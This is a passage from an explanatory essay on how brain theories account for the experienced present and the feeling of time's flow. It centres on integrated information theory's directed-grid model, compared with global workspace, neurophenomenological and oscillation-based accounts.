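Vishne, Gerber and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics*, found a similar difference between the front and back of the brain in ten patients who saw pictures for 300 to 1,500 ms. Visual areas carried information about a picture's category for as long as the picture was shown, plus a short delay. Prefrontal and parietal areas carried it mostly from about 150 to 600 ms after the picture appeared, however long the picture was shown.

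Their recordings also showed that the response weakened by about 80 per cent within 900 ms, while the pattern that distinguished one category from another stayed almost as clear. A face doesn't appear to fade to the same degree when we look at it for a second, so if these areas do maintain the experience, the pattern of activity probably matters more than its strength.

Supporters of global workspace theory have since changed their prediction. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in macaques and mice, with electrodes that can record individual neurons. Supporters now predict that the workspace actively maintains a content for as long as the animal is conscious of it, and ignites at the end of a stimulus only if the animal notices the end. This accounts for the missing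 second ignition but fits poorly with the brief prefrontal and parietal signals that Vishne and colleagues found. The follow-up won't test the new prediction very hard, because the theory can pass the timing test if those areas carry information about the stimulus around the time it appears, even if that information doesn't last.

### A lasting experience and an experience of lasting

These studies are good evidence that visual areas can maintain content for at least 1.5 seconds. If activity in those areas keeps the picture conscious, the studies also count against the idea that seeing always comes in packets of about 300 ms. Vishne and colleagues leave open whether it does, but suggest that any continuous aspect of experience may depend on sensory areas and any separate updates on prefrontal areas.

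Nobody asked the participants how long the pictures seemed to last. By James's argument, the brain might maintain "there is a face" for 1.5 seconds and never represent "it has been there for a while". The pictures also didn't change, so participants had no succession to experience in them. The results therefore provide little evidence about the length of the specious present and no direct evidence about flow.

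A small change to the experiment would test felt duration more directly. Researchers could show the same one-second picture many times and ask on each trial whether it seemed longer or shorter than usual. If visual activity lasted longer on the trials that seemed longer, it would track experienced time as well as clock time, although the judgement might still depend on memory.

### Rhythms inside other rhythms

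The biologist Francisco Varela looked for a brain process to match the experienced present. He distinguished three timescales of neural integration. At about a tenth of a second, the brain registers basic events. At about one second, groups of neurons in distant areas briefly synchronise their activity. At about ten seconds, people describe and narrate what has happened. Varela identified the one-second scale with the experienced present. As his counterpart to Husserl's retention, he proposed that each synchronised group develops from the state left by the previous one, so the present would contain traces of the past without needing a separate record of it.

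Varela wanted careful first-person reports to guide brain research, a programme he called neurophenomenology. Lutz and Thompson, in *Neurophenomenology*, illustrate it with a pilot study in which trained participants stared at a pattern of dots until a three-dimensional shape appeared. Participants reported how ready they had felt just before the shape appeared, and different kinds of readiness went with different patterns of neural synchrony. The study shows that such reports can help make sense of brain activity that otherwise looks like noise. But it was about readiness, so it provides no evidence that a synchronised group of neurons lasts as long as the specious present.

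The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* points out that Husserl never gave one second any special status, and that it isn't obvious what these groups of neurons have in common with his account. The link to retention does seem weak, because a pendulum's position also depends on where it was a moment ago, and nobody thinks the pendulum retains its last position in Husserl's sense.

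Matthew Piper offers a more detailed mechanism in *The ROM Theory of the Specious Present* (2020). ROM stands for re-entrant oscillatory multiplexing. Oscillations are rhythmic changes in how active and excitable neurons are. Multiplexing combines several signals into one, for example when bursts of a fast rhythm occur at particular points in a slow wave. Re-entrant circuits send signals both forward and back between brain areas, so the areas keep adjusting one another.

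Suppose a slow wave lasts one second and a fast rhythm has 40 cycles in that time. Activity for the note C could occur early in the wave and activity for D later. The two would be separate and in order but belong to one process, which is roughly what the extensional model requires. Piper defends a version of that model and thinks the specious present lasts about a second or less, with no fixed length.

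To explain why the brain process produces this particular experience, Piper holds that experience resembles the process in its temporal features. He thinks the order of the brain events explains the order experienced, and their continuity explains why experience seems continuous. This conflicts with Dennett and Kinsbourne's view that the order of brain events can differ from the order experienced.

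Apparent motion is the obvious difficulty for Piper's theory, because people see a spot move towards a second flash before they see the flash. Piper answers that signals take different times along forward and backward routes, so the brain activity behind the motion can come before the activity behind the sight of the second flash. This is plausible for delays of tens of milliseconds. The cutaneous rabbit will be harder to explain, because the theory requires the brain activity behind the felt second tap to be delayed until a later tap arrives, sometimes by several hundred milliseconds. If recordings showed no such delay, the resemblance would fail, so Piper's theory is easier to test than Varela's.

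Georg Northoff's temporo-spatial theory covers a much wider range of rhythms. It emphasises the brain's spontaneous activity, which continues with or without a stimulus. Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, argue that experience has brief contents within a longer, more continuous stream, and that integrated information theory deals only with the brief contents. Northoff's theory explains the stream through slow brain activity that contains faster activity. Slow waves, at 0.1 to 1 cycles per second, last one to ten seconds each, and the slowest waves in the theory last almost three hours.

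Researchers in this tradition measure how closely brain activity resembles earlier activity after various delays. If the resemblance lasts for several seconds, the brain's present state still depends on what it was doing then. Kent and Wittmann regard this as the most promising of the theories they review, and note that researchers have used the approach to explain how consciousness breaks down under general anaesthesia. That is evidence about whether someone is conscious, but it doesn't show how much time a conscious person experiences at once. Northoff's theory includes rhythms of every length from a fraction of a second to hours, so it can match any estimate of the specious present. He needs to explain why a three-second wave, rather than a three-hour one, should set its length.

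### Disrupting one timescale at a time

In *Time and time again* (2021), Ishan Singhal and Narayanan Srinivasan reconcile the three philosophical models by proposing a hierarchy in which each is right about a different timescale. Experience updates every 30 to 50 ms in snapshots too brief to seem extended. Contents that seem extended update over 200 to 500 ms, as on the extensional model. What has just happened fades over three to five seconds, as on the retentional model.

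Singhal and Srinivasan tested the hierarchy in *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* (2025) using continuous flash suppression. In this method, one eye sees a target while the other sees a flickering pattern that keeps the target out of awareness for a while. They reasoned that a flicker should interfere most with processes that run at a similar speed. They ran four tasks, each with 12 people, using flickers of 1, 4, 10 and 25 cycles per second (Hz). The 10 Hz flicker, which is standard in such studies, served as a benchmark.

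| Task | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Press a key when a hidden face appears | slowest at 4 Hz | slowest at 4 Hz, but not significantly slower than at 10 Hz |
| Find a hidden oval | slowest at 10 Hz | slowest at 10 Hz |
| Press a key when hidden shapes appear | at 25 Hz, shapes that form an illusory square lose their usual head start | no significant head start at 25 Hz or at 10 Hz |
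| Press a key when a visible face disappears | latest at 1 Hz | latest at 1 Hz, but not significantly later than at 25 Hz |

The pattern is broadly what Singhal and Srinivasan predicted, and a single process running at one speed is unlikely to have produced all of it. But they acknowledge that some of the differences could be due to the stimuli, which also varied between tasks.

The last result matters most for the specious present, but it may have a simpler explanation, which is that a pattern that changes only once a second is bad at hiding a face. In the first task, faces broke through much sooner at 1 Hz than at 4 Hz, as expected if the slow flicker were weak. Singhal and Srinivasan reply that very slow patterns suppressed targets best in another study, but those patterns changed smoothly, while their own flashed.

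They also accept that the flicker might have disrupted unconscious processing before the experience began. If so, the experiments would reveal several timescales in the preparation of an experience, while the experience itself could be a snapshot.

### Whether a matching period explains the present

Kent and Wittmann think that time gives neuroscientists an unusual opportunity because brain activity and experience can share temporal features. Neurons don't have to turn red when someone sees red, but they do take time. Kent and Wittmann conclude that researchers could find a mechanism for time consciousness as well as a correlate. They reject the view of Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog that an experience of motion "does not extend in time, it only *seems* to". They reply that how the experience seems is what needs explaining, and that anyone who says it only seems to extend would have to deny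 that time exists.

Only the first half of this reply is right. A retentionalist can accept that time exists and that experience seems extended, and still hold that a brief brain state represents the whole stretch of time. The brain state then need not last as long as the stretch it represents, so researchers searching for a process that lasts three seconds could be looking for the wrong thing.

Even if the lengths should match, a match is easy to find. A resting heart, for example, beats about once a second, which is within the usual range of estimates for the specious present. Singhal and Srinivasan note that the times in their experiments fell roughly within their three-to-five-second range for the specious present. But in most of the tasks, those were the times people needed to find or notice a target, and they could have been much longer or shorter without changing how much people experienced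 at once.

Vargas, Canales-Johnson and Fuentes (2013), in *Francisco Varela’s neurophenomenology of time*, raise a deeper objection to Varela. They argue that when he matches a level of neural integration to a level of experience, the time on both sides is clock time. A synchronised group may last one second, and psychologists may find that people can grasp about one second of sound. That correlates two measurements but doesn't explain why one part of the second should seem earlier than another, or why the second should seem to pass. Varela wanted more than a correlation. He thought that descriptions of experience and findings about the brain should constrain and correct each other. That is a sensible way to do research, but it doesn't yet explain felt time.

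Researchers could test whether a brain rhythm affects the specious present by changing the rhythm. Suppose a slow wave with a one-second cycle sets the length of the specious present. If gentle electrical stimulation stretched the cycle to 1.2 seconds, people should be able to hear notes slightly further apart as a single phrase. Their memory for the notes and their ability to tell two clicks apart would have to stay the same, since otherwise the stimulation might simply have improved their recall or hearing. A positive result would be strong evidence that the length of the specious present depends on the wave.

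That would still be evidence only about the length of the conscious moment. Piper's proposal that brain events resemble experience is the best attempt among these theories to explain why a rhythm should feel like anything temporal, and it could explain why the note D seems to follow C in a tune. But D also follows C in a recording of the tune, where nothing slips into the past, so matching the order of the notes doesn't explain why they seem to slip away. The resemblance doesn't explain a centred now either, because each part of the brain wave is equally present when it occurs.

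## How integrated information theory accounts for flow

Piper looks for brain events that follow one another as the notes of a tune do. Comolatti and colleagues, working from integrated information theory (IIT), instead think that time can feel as though it flows without anything in the brain flowing. In their view, this feeling depends on how the units in a row of neurons can affect one another while the row is in a single brief state. They have worked this out for a row of seven simulated units.

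Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan, in *In search of lost time*, had complained that IIT neglected temporal experience despite its claim to put first-person experience first. Comolatti and colleagues released their IIT account of flow as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *iScience* in 2025.

### An experience as a structure of causes and effects

Tononi starts with experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to match it, whereas most neuroscientists start with the brain and ask how it could produce experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives the current mathematical version of his theory. It starts from five properties that every possible experience should have: it exists for its own subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has a structure.

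Tononi and his colleagues turn these properties into requirements for a physical system. They consider only the system's causal power, meaning how its units can affect one another. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) call a set of units a "complex" if it meets the requirements and is more integrated than any overlapping set. They think the main complex in the human brain lies mostly in the back and centre of the cortex.

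A complex contains many smaller groups of units, which can have causes and effects within it. The theory has five terms for these:

- A mechanism is a group of units in their current state. It can be a single unit, the whole complex or anything in between.
- Its cause purview is the group of units whose previous state the mechanism's current state does most to pin down.
- Its effect purview is the group of units whose next state the mechanism's current state does most to pin down.
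- A distinction is a mechanism together with its cause and its effect.
- A relation is an overlap among the causes and effects of one or more distinctions, where they involve the same units in the same state.

The distinctions and relations together form the cause-effect structure. Tononi and Boly claim that the structure of an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of the complex in its current state. The things a person can tell apart within the experience should correspond to distinctions, and the way those things fit together to relations.

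A mechanism yields a distinction only if its cause and effect are irreducible, which means that they depend on the mechanism as a whole. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, illustrate the test with two neighbouring units, C and D, in a row where every unit is off. To test the pair's effect on C's next state, they cut the connection from C to itself, the one from D to C, or both, by replacing the signal with noise. They then measure how much each cut changes the probabilities:

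d = max over S of | p(S) × log [p(S) / p_cut(S)] |

Here p(S) is the probability of a next state S with the connections intact, and p_cut(S) is its probability after the cut. Only the least damaging cut counts, because a whole is only as unified as the weakest connection between its parts. In this case, that cut severs the connection from D to C and scores 0.041. If it had scored zero, D would have contributed nothing, and the pair would have had no joint effect on C.

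Haun and Tononi repeat the test for every group of units that the pair might affect. C and D together score highest, at 0.081, so they form the pair's effect purview. They also form its cause purview, with a score of 0.052. The distinction as a whole receives the lower of the two scores.

### Four properties of felt flow

Comolatti and colleagues call the parts of temporal experience "moments". A moment can be as short as an instant or as long as the whole specious present. In the opening of Beethoven's Fifth, one moment might contain a single G, while another contains two Gs and the gap between them. They call the recent end of the specious present the "now" and the other end the "then".

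In their view, four properties are necessary and sufficient for felt flow:

- Directedness: each moment points away from itself, from the now towards the then.
- Directed inclusion: each moment contains shorter moments and lies within longer ones. Forward inclusion is towards the now, where the shorter moment shares the longer one's latest instant. Backward inclusion is towards the then, where the two share their earliest instant.
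- Directed connection: each moment partly overlaps an earlier moment and a later one, and each overlap is itself a moment.
- Directed fusion: two overlapping moments together make up a longer moment that contains both of them and nothing else.

The limits of the present create some exceptions. For example, the whole present does not lie within a longer moment, and a moment that starts at the now has no successor.

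In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) defend three of the properties by asking what time would feel like without them. A moment that contained no other moments would feel like an instant, and one that was not part of any other would feel like the whole present. Without connection, two notes would seem to have no definite interval between them. Without fusion, time would seem fragmented.

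These arguments are plausible, but they mostly explain why the present seems extended and continuous. A line on a page also has parts that contain one another, overlap and join up. Directedness therefore has to explain most of what is special about flow, and it is the hardest property to check. A listener can easily notice that two Gs belong to a longer phrase, but it is less obvious what she should look for to decide whether a moment points away from itself.

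### The seven-unit model

The model is a directed grid of seven units in a row, which Comolatti and colleagues assume to be part of a larger complex. Each unit is on (+1) or off (−1). They write the row's state as abcDefG, with capital letters for the units that are on, D and G. G is at the now end and a at the then end.

Each unit has three outgoing connections within the row:

| Connection | Weight |
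|---|---|
| to its neighbour on the then side | 0.6 |
| to itself | 0.3 |
| to its neighbour on the now side | 0.1 |

The units at the two ends have only one neighbour each.

Seven more units, outside the complex, bring in signals from the ear. They form a delay line. A signal enters at G′ and moves one place at a time towards a′. Each delay-line unit also switches its partner in the grid on or off. If each step takes about 30 ms, the grid always carries a trace of roughly the last 210 ms. The state abcDefG then means that one brief sound has just arrived and another arrived about 90 ms earlier.

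The delay line, not the grid, passes the sounds along. The grid's own connections help each unit stay in the state the delay line has put it in. Comolatti and colleagues describe this as the grid "endorsing" its state.

A unit's activation function combines two rules, and the unit follows whichever gives a probability further from 50 per cent. Under one rule, it reliably matches its sensory input. Under the other, it responds to itself and its neighbours:

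P(on) = 1 / (1 + exp[−s × Σ(I × w × I\*)])

In this formula, s is the unit's current state, w is the weight of an incoming connection, I is the current state of the unit that sends it, and I\* is any state that the sender might be in. The product I × I\* is +1 if I\* is the same as the sender's current state and −1 if it is the opposite. The formula gives the probability that a unit will keep its current state, and each sender raises or lowers that probability according to its weight.

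Unit D, for example, receives a connection of 0.6 from e, 0.3 from itself and 0.1 from c. If all three are in their current states, the weights add up to 1 and D has a 73 per cent chance of staying on. If only e were in the opposite state, the total would be 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the chance would fall to 45 per cent. If only c were in the opposite state, the chance would be 69 per cent. D therefore depends much more on e, its neighbour on the now side, than on c, its neighbour on the then side.

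The direction reverses when we look at what a unit affects. If we know only that e is in its current state, and treat all other units as equally likely to be on or off, d has a 64 per cent chance of keeping its state, while f, on the other side of e, has only 52 per cent. This calculation is much simpler than the full test for irreducibility, but it shows why causes in the model tend to lie towards the now and effects towards the then.

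Real synapses don't normally switch between increasing and reducing activity depending on the state of the neurons they join. Comolatti and colleagues assume that short-term plasticity, a rapid change in the strength of connections, would have the same effect.

The model's seven units can form 127 different groups, from single units to the whole row, and each group is a candidate mechanism. Comolatti and colleagues tested all of them and found that 79 specify distinctions and the other 48 are reducible. They then looked at relations between pairs of distinctions, which could number at most 3,081. Relations can also join three or more distinctions, so the full structure could be far larger.

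Nearly a third of the 79 distinctions come from groups of adjacent units, and Comolatti and colleagues concentrate on these when they match distinctions to moments. More than two-thirds therefore have no specific counterpart in their description of experience, although IIT implies that the whole structure should match. They reply that introspection can't pick out single distinctions, so we have to compare larger parts of the structure with larger parts of the experience. That is reasonable, but it makes a mismatch harder to detect.

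### Where each property appears

Comolatti and colleagues use four distinctions to show how the model produces the properties of felt flow. The last column below shows the period in which sounds would have reached the grid units in each mechanism, at 30 ms per unit:

| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | Time before the clock now |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDef | Def | cDe | 30–150 ms |
| bcDe | cDe | bcD | 60–180 ms |
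| cDe | De | cD | 60–150 ms |
| bcDef | cDef | bcDe | 30–180 ms |

The same letters can name a mechanism or the units in a cause or effect. For example, the mechanism bcDe has the effect bcD, and bcDe is also the effect of the mechanism bcDef.

**Directedness.** The cause and effect of the distinction cDef share the units D and e. But f belongs only to the cause and c only to the effect, so the cause lies closer to the now and the effect closer to the then. All four distinctions have this offset, which Comolatti and colleagues identify with the way the moment points away from itself.

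**Directed connection.** The effect of cDef is cDe, which is also the whole cause of bcDe, but the effect of bcDe (bcD) shares only D with the cause of cDef (Def). This asymmetry orders the two moments, with bcDe as the predecessor and cDef as the successor. Their overlap is also a moment, because the mechanism cDe specifies its own distinction.

**Directed inclusion.** The longer moment bcDef contains cDef by forward inclusion, meaning that the cause of bcDef, which covers units c to f, includes the whole cause and effect of cDef. It contains bcDe by backward inclusion, meaning that the effect of bcDef, which covers units b to e, includes the whole cause and effect of bcDe. The short moment cDe is contained in the same manner at the now end of bcDe and the then end of cDef.

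**Directed fusion.** The moment bcDef is the fusion of two shorter moments, cDef and bcDe, because its causes and effects cover exactly the same units, b to f, as theirs do together.

The earlier sound is at D, so it belongs to all four moments. The later sound is at G and belongs to none of them, but other distinctions in the model include it. These relations don't determine whether the sound at D is a violin or a door. Comolatti and colleagues suggest that small, tightly connected groups of neurons attached to each position in the grid would account for pitch, loudness and timbre.

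In the model, the relations also define duration and interval. A moment's duration is the number of instants it contains, and the interval between two moments is the shortest moment that connects to both. A moment's place in the present depends on which longer moments contain it. This account is more informative than Herzog and colleagues' proposal that the brain attaches a label such as "50 ms" to a percept, because it explains a moment's length by its relations to shorter moments within the same experience rather than by a stored number. The account still works only if such relations feel like something.

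### Flow without a process

The whole structure belongs to a single state of the grid. Comolatti and colleagues suppose that this state lasts about 30 ms of clock time, while the present it supports covers about 210 ms. The sound at D stopped long before the current state began, but it is part of the present experience because D is on now. Tononi and Boly sum up their view as "being is not happening" and write that an experience of flowing time "would not flow at all over clock time".

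If silence follows the latest sound, the next two states of the row are abCdeFg and aBcdEfg, with each sound moving towards the then. This movement happens between experiences, so by James's argument it cannot by itself be experienced. According to Comolatti and colleagues, felt flow is instead already complete in each state. The directed structure makes time feel as though it flows, while the changing position of the sounds determines what someone hears and where in the present she hears it.

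A structure that exists in a single state can still be causal, because IIT considers what the units would do under various conditions. As *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025) explains, the structure depends on possible transitions between states, none of which has to take place. Similarly, a glass is fragile now even if nobody ever drops it. Comolatti and colleagues' account requires the grid to have its causal tendencies at the moment of the experience, but no signal has to travel along the grid during that moment.

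The model also allows time to flow in silence. Its formula for neighbouring units' influence depends on whether each sender is in its current state, not on whether it is on or off. Seven silent units therefore have the same pattern of influence as a row in which two are on. This fits the example of *4′33″*, but Comolatti and colleagues chose an activation function with this feature, so the model doesn't show that real neurons would behave the same way.

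The 210 ms figure comes from modelling seven units of 30 ms each, and is not a prediction about the length of the specious present. Comolatti and colleagues used seven units because the calculations become extremely demanding as a system grows. At 30 ms per unit, a present of one second would need about 33 units, and one of three seconds would need 100. The 30 ms figure is also an assumption. In IIT, a state should last for whatever length of time gives the complex the most integrated information, but nobody has calculated that for a brain. The figure is based instead on what seems plausible for neurons, and it agrees with experiments on the shortest time differences people can detect.

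Even so, distinguishing the length of a state from the length of the present offers an answer to Kent and Wittmann's objection that the experiences IIT describes are too short to contain a phrase such as "Hey Jude". If Comolatti and colleagues are right, a brain state of 30 ms could support an experience of the whole phrase, provided the grid had enough units and the delay line preserved the sounds long enough.

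The grid's contents also don't have to match the order of events exactly. Connections from higher brain areas could change the units near the "then" end after a sound or a touch had arrived, which would allow for postdiction. Hearing a familiar melody could involve a second grid in a higher area, with units that extend beyond the "now". Activity in those units would correspond to the note the listener expects, and so to Husserl's protention. Comolatti and colleagues offer both ideas as sketches and have not calculated the structure of either.

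### Why space does not seem to flow

Tononi's group had already used the same approach to explain why space feels extended. Haun and Tononi start with the experience of looking at the night sky. A viewer can pick out a single star, a constellation or half the sky, and Haun and Tononi call any such region a "spot". Spots contain one another, overlap and join up, as moments do. But they have no direction, and each spot seems simply to be where it is. Haun and Tononi describe this as the spot overlapping with itself, a property IIT researchers call reflexivity.

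Their model is a row of eight units in which every connection to a neighbour has the same strength. With every unit off, 133 of the 255 candidate mechanisms specify distinctions. Grasso and colleagues show the difference between the two kinds of grid with a mechanism of three adjacent units, CDE:

| | Felt space | Felt time |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the experience | spot | moment |
| Type of grid | undirected, with equal connections on both sides | directed, with a stronger connection on one side |
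| Cause of CDE | CDE | DE |
| Effect of CDE | CDE | CD |
| Basic property | reflexivity | directedness |

In the undirected grid, the cause and effect cover the same units, so inclusion, connection and fusion have no direction. In the directed grid, the cause and effect cover different units, so these relations have a direction. A single change in the wiring could therefore explain both the similarities between felt space and felt time and the main difference between them. This counts in IIT's favour, because most theories of felt time don't address why space feels different.

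The published models differ in more than direction, however, so they are not an ideal comparison. In the model of space, each unit connects to itself with a weight of 1 and to each neighbour with a weight of ¼. That model also uses a different activation function. Haun and Tononi report that changing such details made no qualitative difference to their results. Still, it would be more convincing to start with one grid whose two sideways weights were both 0.35, shift them gradually to 0.6 and 0.1, and see when the causes and effects separated.

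Other work on space helps explain why Comolatti and colleagues don't identify felt time with the delay line. *Of maps and grids* (2021) compares a grid with a "map" that has no connections between neighbouring units. An observer could use the map to find out where stimuli were, but the map's units don't causally constrain one another, so it lacks the structure that IIT associates with extended space.

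A delay line preserves the order of sounds and has a direction, but under IIT it can't be a complex, because its signals travel only one way and a purely one-way system has no integrated information as a whole. Comolatti and colleagues add that a delay line represents time only to someone who already knows what time is like. An engineer can work out from it which sound came first, but that doesn't mean the delay line experiences one sound as coming after another.

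The account of space also started from more evidence than the account of time. Researchers already knew that much of the visual cortex has a grid-like organisation, so Haun and Tononi could ask whether this wiring would explain felt space. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes a test of their account, based on the idea that people may experience less space where they have less visual cortex. Comolatti and colleagues reasoned from the experience of time to the wiring it would require, and the auditory cortex is only a suggestion about where to look for that wiring.

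### How the account compares with the three models

Comolatti and colleagues think that IIT combines elements of each of the main philosophical models. Like the snapshot model, it implies that experience consists of brief states, each lasting perhaps 30 ms. Grasso and colleagues accordingly use "an experience" for the shortest complete experience, not for something that unfolds over several seconds. But each state presents a succession of moments, so it is not a snapshot in the sense Chuard defends.

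This makes IIT's account much closer to the retentional model. It also suggests why a listener who hears C and then D doesn't hear a chord. The two notes belong to different positions in a directed structure, whereas the notes of a chord would share a position. Comolatti and colleagues object that retentional theorists describe only some aspects of the experience of succession and don't identify a physical structure that could account for it.

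That complaint is fair to Husserl, who wasn't trying to give a physical theory, but less fair to Grush, who proposes a mechanism. IIT differs from his account mainly in what the mechanism has to do. Grush's trajectory estimate represents earlier and later positions because of how it stands for events in the world. In IIT, the order of moments has to come from causal relations within the system, whether or not those moments correspond to anything outside it.

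IIT's structure also differs from Husserl's nested retentions. In the directed grid, short moments lie within longer ones, but no part of the current state represents what the previous state was like. The listener therefore experiences C slipping away because the moments that contain it are directed, not because she is aware of where it was a moment ago. This account is simpler than Husserl's, but it relies on directedness alone to explain what he explained by nesting.

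Comolatti and colleagues agree with extensional theorists such as Dainton that relations of succession give experience its structure, but they reject the claim that an experience lasting half a second must occupy half a second of clock time. They also say it is unclear how parts of an experience could physically overlap across clock time.

Overlap itself is fairly easy to understand, since two stretches of a process can share a part. But extensional theorists lack an explanation of why sharing a part should make two stretches belong together in experience. IIT offers an explanation because its relations are overlaps of causes and effects within a system that forms a single whole. An extensionalist who accepted this approach could ask why the whole has to fit into a single state. Comolatti and colleagues' answer depends on IIT's rule that each complex has one definite timescale, so it will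 not persuade anyone who rejects the rest of the theory.

By the definitions of the three models, IIT's account is retentional. It includes a detailed proposal about the physical structure of the experience and an argument that this structure is enough to account for flow.

### A chemistry of experience

In August 2026, Grasso and colleagues restated the account as part of what they call a "chemistry of experience". They hope to explain experiences through a few kinds of distinctions and relations, as chemists explain a huge variety of substances through a small number of elements and the bonds between them. In this analogy, spots and moments correspond to elements, and inclusion, connection and fusion correspond to bonds. Reflexivity and directedness correspond to an atom's outer electrons, which determine how it can bond.

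On this analogy, a small group of moments such as cDef, bcDe, cDe and bcDef is like a molecule. Grasso and colleagues suggest that such a group already begins to feel like flow. Larger directed grids would produce longer flows, just as atoms of one element can form different substances by combining differently.

Grasso and colleagues extend the approach to objects, which bind particular features to a general concept. A reader sees certain marks both as this particular "s" and as an instance of the letter S. They trace this to a branching hierarchy of units, rather than the grids they propose for space and time. Experiences of objects, space and time can combine. Someone reading a sentence sees its last word as a familiar object in a certain place on the page, while the words before it recede into the recent past.

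The restatement includes no new calculation of felt flow. It mainly shows how the account of time fits with the accounts of other experiences. The account of objects is still incomplete, however, and Grasso and colleagues describe their approach to colours and sounds as a proof of concept. They also warn that the analogy with chemistry misleads if taken too far. One difference is that nobody can isolate a moment the way chemists isolate oxygen to study how it reacts, because in IIT a moment owes much of its character to its relations with other moments.

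The comparison does commit Grasso and colleagues to using their terms consistently. An oxygen atom has the same number of outer electrons in water as in rust, and directedness must likewise mean the same thing wherever it occurs in the main complex. If neuroscientists found directed grids in a part of the complex that contributed only to the experience of a still, silent expanse, Grasso and colleagues could not then claim that the same structure produces flow in hearing but stillness in vision.

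## Whether a static causal structure can account for flow

If an experience is identical to a causal structure, changing the structure should change the experience. Grasso and colleagues predict such changes even when brain activity and behaviour stay comparable, and they accept that not finding them would count against IIT. Comolatti and colleagues make several more specific predictions about felt time. Neither paper reports testing any of these predictions.

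### Predictions and possible tests

Comolatti and colleagues give few experimental details, so the tests in this table go beyond their paper:

| Prediction | Possible test | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A single brief state of the grid, lasting about 30 ms, is enough for an extended present | Switch on two units at the same moment and ask whether the person hears two sounds in succession | The brain may use position to represent time, as other theories allow |
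| A grid with more units gives a longer present | Compare people whose grids differ in length | Signals may travel more slowly in some people |
| Stimulating the "now" end makes a sound seem current, and stimulating the "then" end makes it seem just past | Stimulate one unit at a time and have the person match each sound to a flash | Signals from one site may take longer to reach the rest of the brain |
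| Changing the strength of connections alters flow even if activity stays the same | Weaken the connections between neighbours while the same sounds switch on the same units | The change may affect how people judge or describe time |

In the seven-unit model, D and G are normally on together after two sounds 90 ms apart. According to IIT, if an experimenter switched both units on at once, the person should hear one sound after the other. Piper's theory ties the order people experience to the order of brain events, so it implies that the sounds should seem simultaneous. But Grush also thinks that a brief brain state can represent several moments, so hearing the sounds in order would support retentional theories generally rather than IIT specifically.

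Stimulating D alone should have a stranger effect, making the person hear a sound that seems to have happened about a tenth of a second ago, even though they never heard it as happening now.

The prediction about longer grids is hard to test because the clock time the present covers depends on the speed of the delay line as well as the number of instants. On this account, how long the present feels depends only on the number of instants. If each step took 40 ms instead of 30, seven units would cover 280 ms instead of 210, but the present would still contain seven instants and should feel no longer. Experimenters who measured only the longest gap at which two clicks still seem present together could not tell a long grid from a slow delay line.

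IIT should also predict how long an instant lasts. In *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can currently calculate this for a brain, even in principle. IIT's formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present one. In most descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier states, so the formulas give no definite answer. A more detailed description wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because IIT requires comparing all levels of description, and the formulas fail at some of them.

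The prediction about connection strengths is the most distinctive. Comolatti and colleagues suggest it could explain why time seems to slow down or speed up with strong emotions, deep meditation or drugs. These cases are poor tests of the prediction, because they presumably change brain activity as well as connections. They also concern how fast time seems to pass, not felt flow.

Barrett and colleagues note that, under IIT, inactive units can contribute to experience, because experience depends on what units could do. If an experimenter disabled silent units in the grid, the flow should therefore change even though the pattern of activity stayed the same. Theories that tie experience to activity imply that the flow should not change.

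However, some of the person's behaviour must change, or nobody would find out that her experience had changed. The prediction makes most sense if she can still put the notes in order and tap along with them, but describes the flow differently.

### Looking for directed grids

None of these experiments can be done until someone finds a directed grid in the brain. Grasso and colleagues compare the proposed grids to the wiring of early auditory cortex, and think that areas for visual motion may also contain them. They don't report finding a row of neurons with stronger connections on one side.

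Neurons that respond to order or duration would not be enough. Some brainstem neurons detect microsecond differences between sounds at the two ears, and a group of cells in the hypothalamus tracks the time of day, but people are not aware of either process. Comolatti and colleagues think such neurons lie outside the main complex. A one-way chain in the auditory cortex wouldn't settle the matter either, because it might be only a delay line. Their paper is a little confusing on this point, because their model keeps the delay line outside the complex, but they suggest when discussing anatomy that the same grids could serve as delay lines and support flow.

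Tests of the account of space are further along. Grasso and colleagues cite 2017 work by Song and colleagues as suggesting that a change in connectivity alone can alter the distances people see. They also expect damage to part of the visual cortex to pull the surrounding space together, rather than just leave a hole in it. By the same reasoning, damage to the middle of a directed grid should make the sounds on either side of the missing moments seem closer together in time. The 2025 adversarial collaboration tested how long brain areas carry information about a picture, so it doesn't bear on whether a brief state can support a flowing present.

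### Continuity, timescales and an axiom of time

Singhal and colleagues published their critique in 2022, before the directed-grid account existed. One of their targets was a 2015 paper in which Tononi and Christof Koch suggested that the "seemingly continuous" stream of consciousness is a series of separate snapshots. Singhal and colleagues argue that this makes continuity an illusion, which is a particular problem for IIT. Another theory could say that a discontinuous brain process causes an appearance of continuity, but IIT identifies experience with a physical structure, so if the experience is continuous, the structure should be too.

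The directed grid resolves this objection within a single present. Its moments overlap and fuse without gaps, so the continuity is a real property of the structure. The transition from one present to the next is harder to explain. Comolatti and colleagues say that structures close together in clock time will be nearly identical, but by James's argument, a series of similar experiences is not an experience of continuity. They could reply that nobody experiences the transition, because each present contains most of what the previous one contained. This reply seems good, since a listener could notice a gap only if it appeared within one of her presents.

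Comolatti and colleagues' account may still be inconsistent with the earlier theory, because its windows of clock time seem to overlap. Tononi and Koch held that successive experiences should occupy separate windows, so that the same causes would not count twice. Comolatti and colleagues say that, in principle, a new structure arises at every tick of clock time, from a state that reaches back about 30 ms.

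Singhal and colleagues also object that IIT ties each experience to one timescale. Someone listening to speech uses differences of a millisecond or two to locate the voice, but follows its intonation over a couple of seconds. They take another example from Grush, in which a melody repeats the same five notes in three successive bars. The notes sound different in the third bar because of the two before it.

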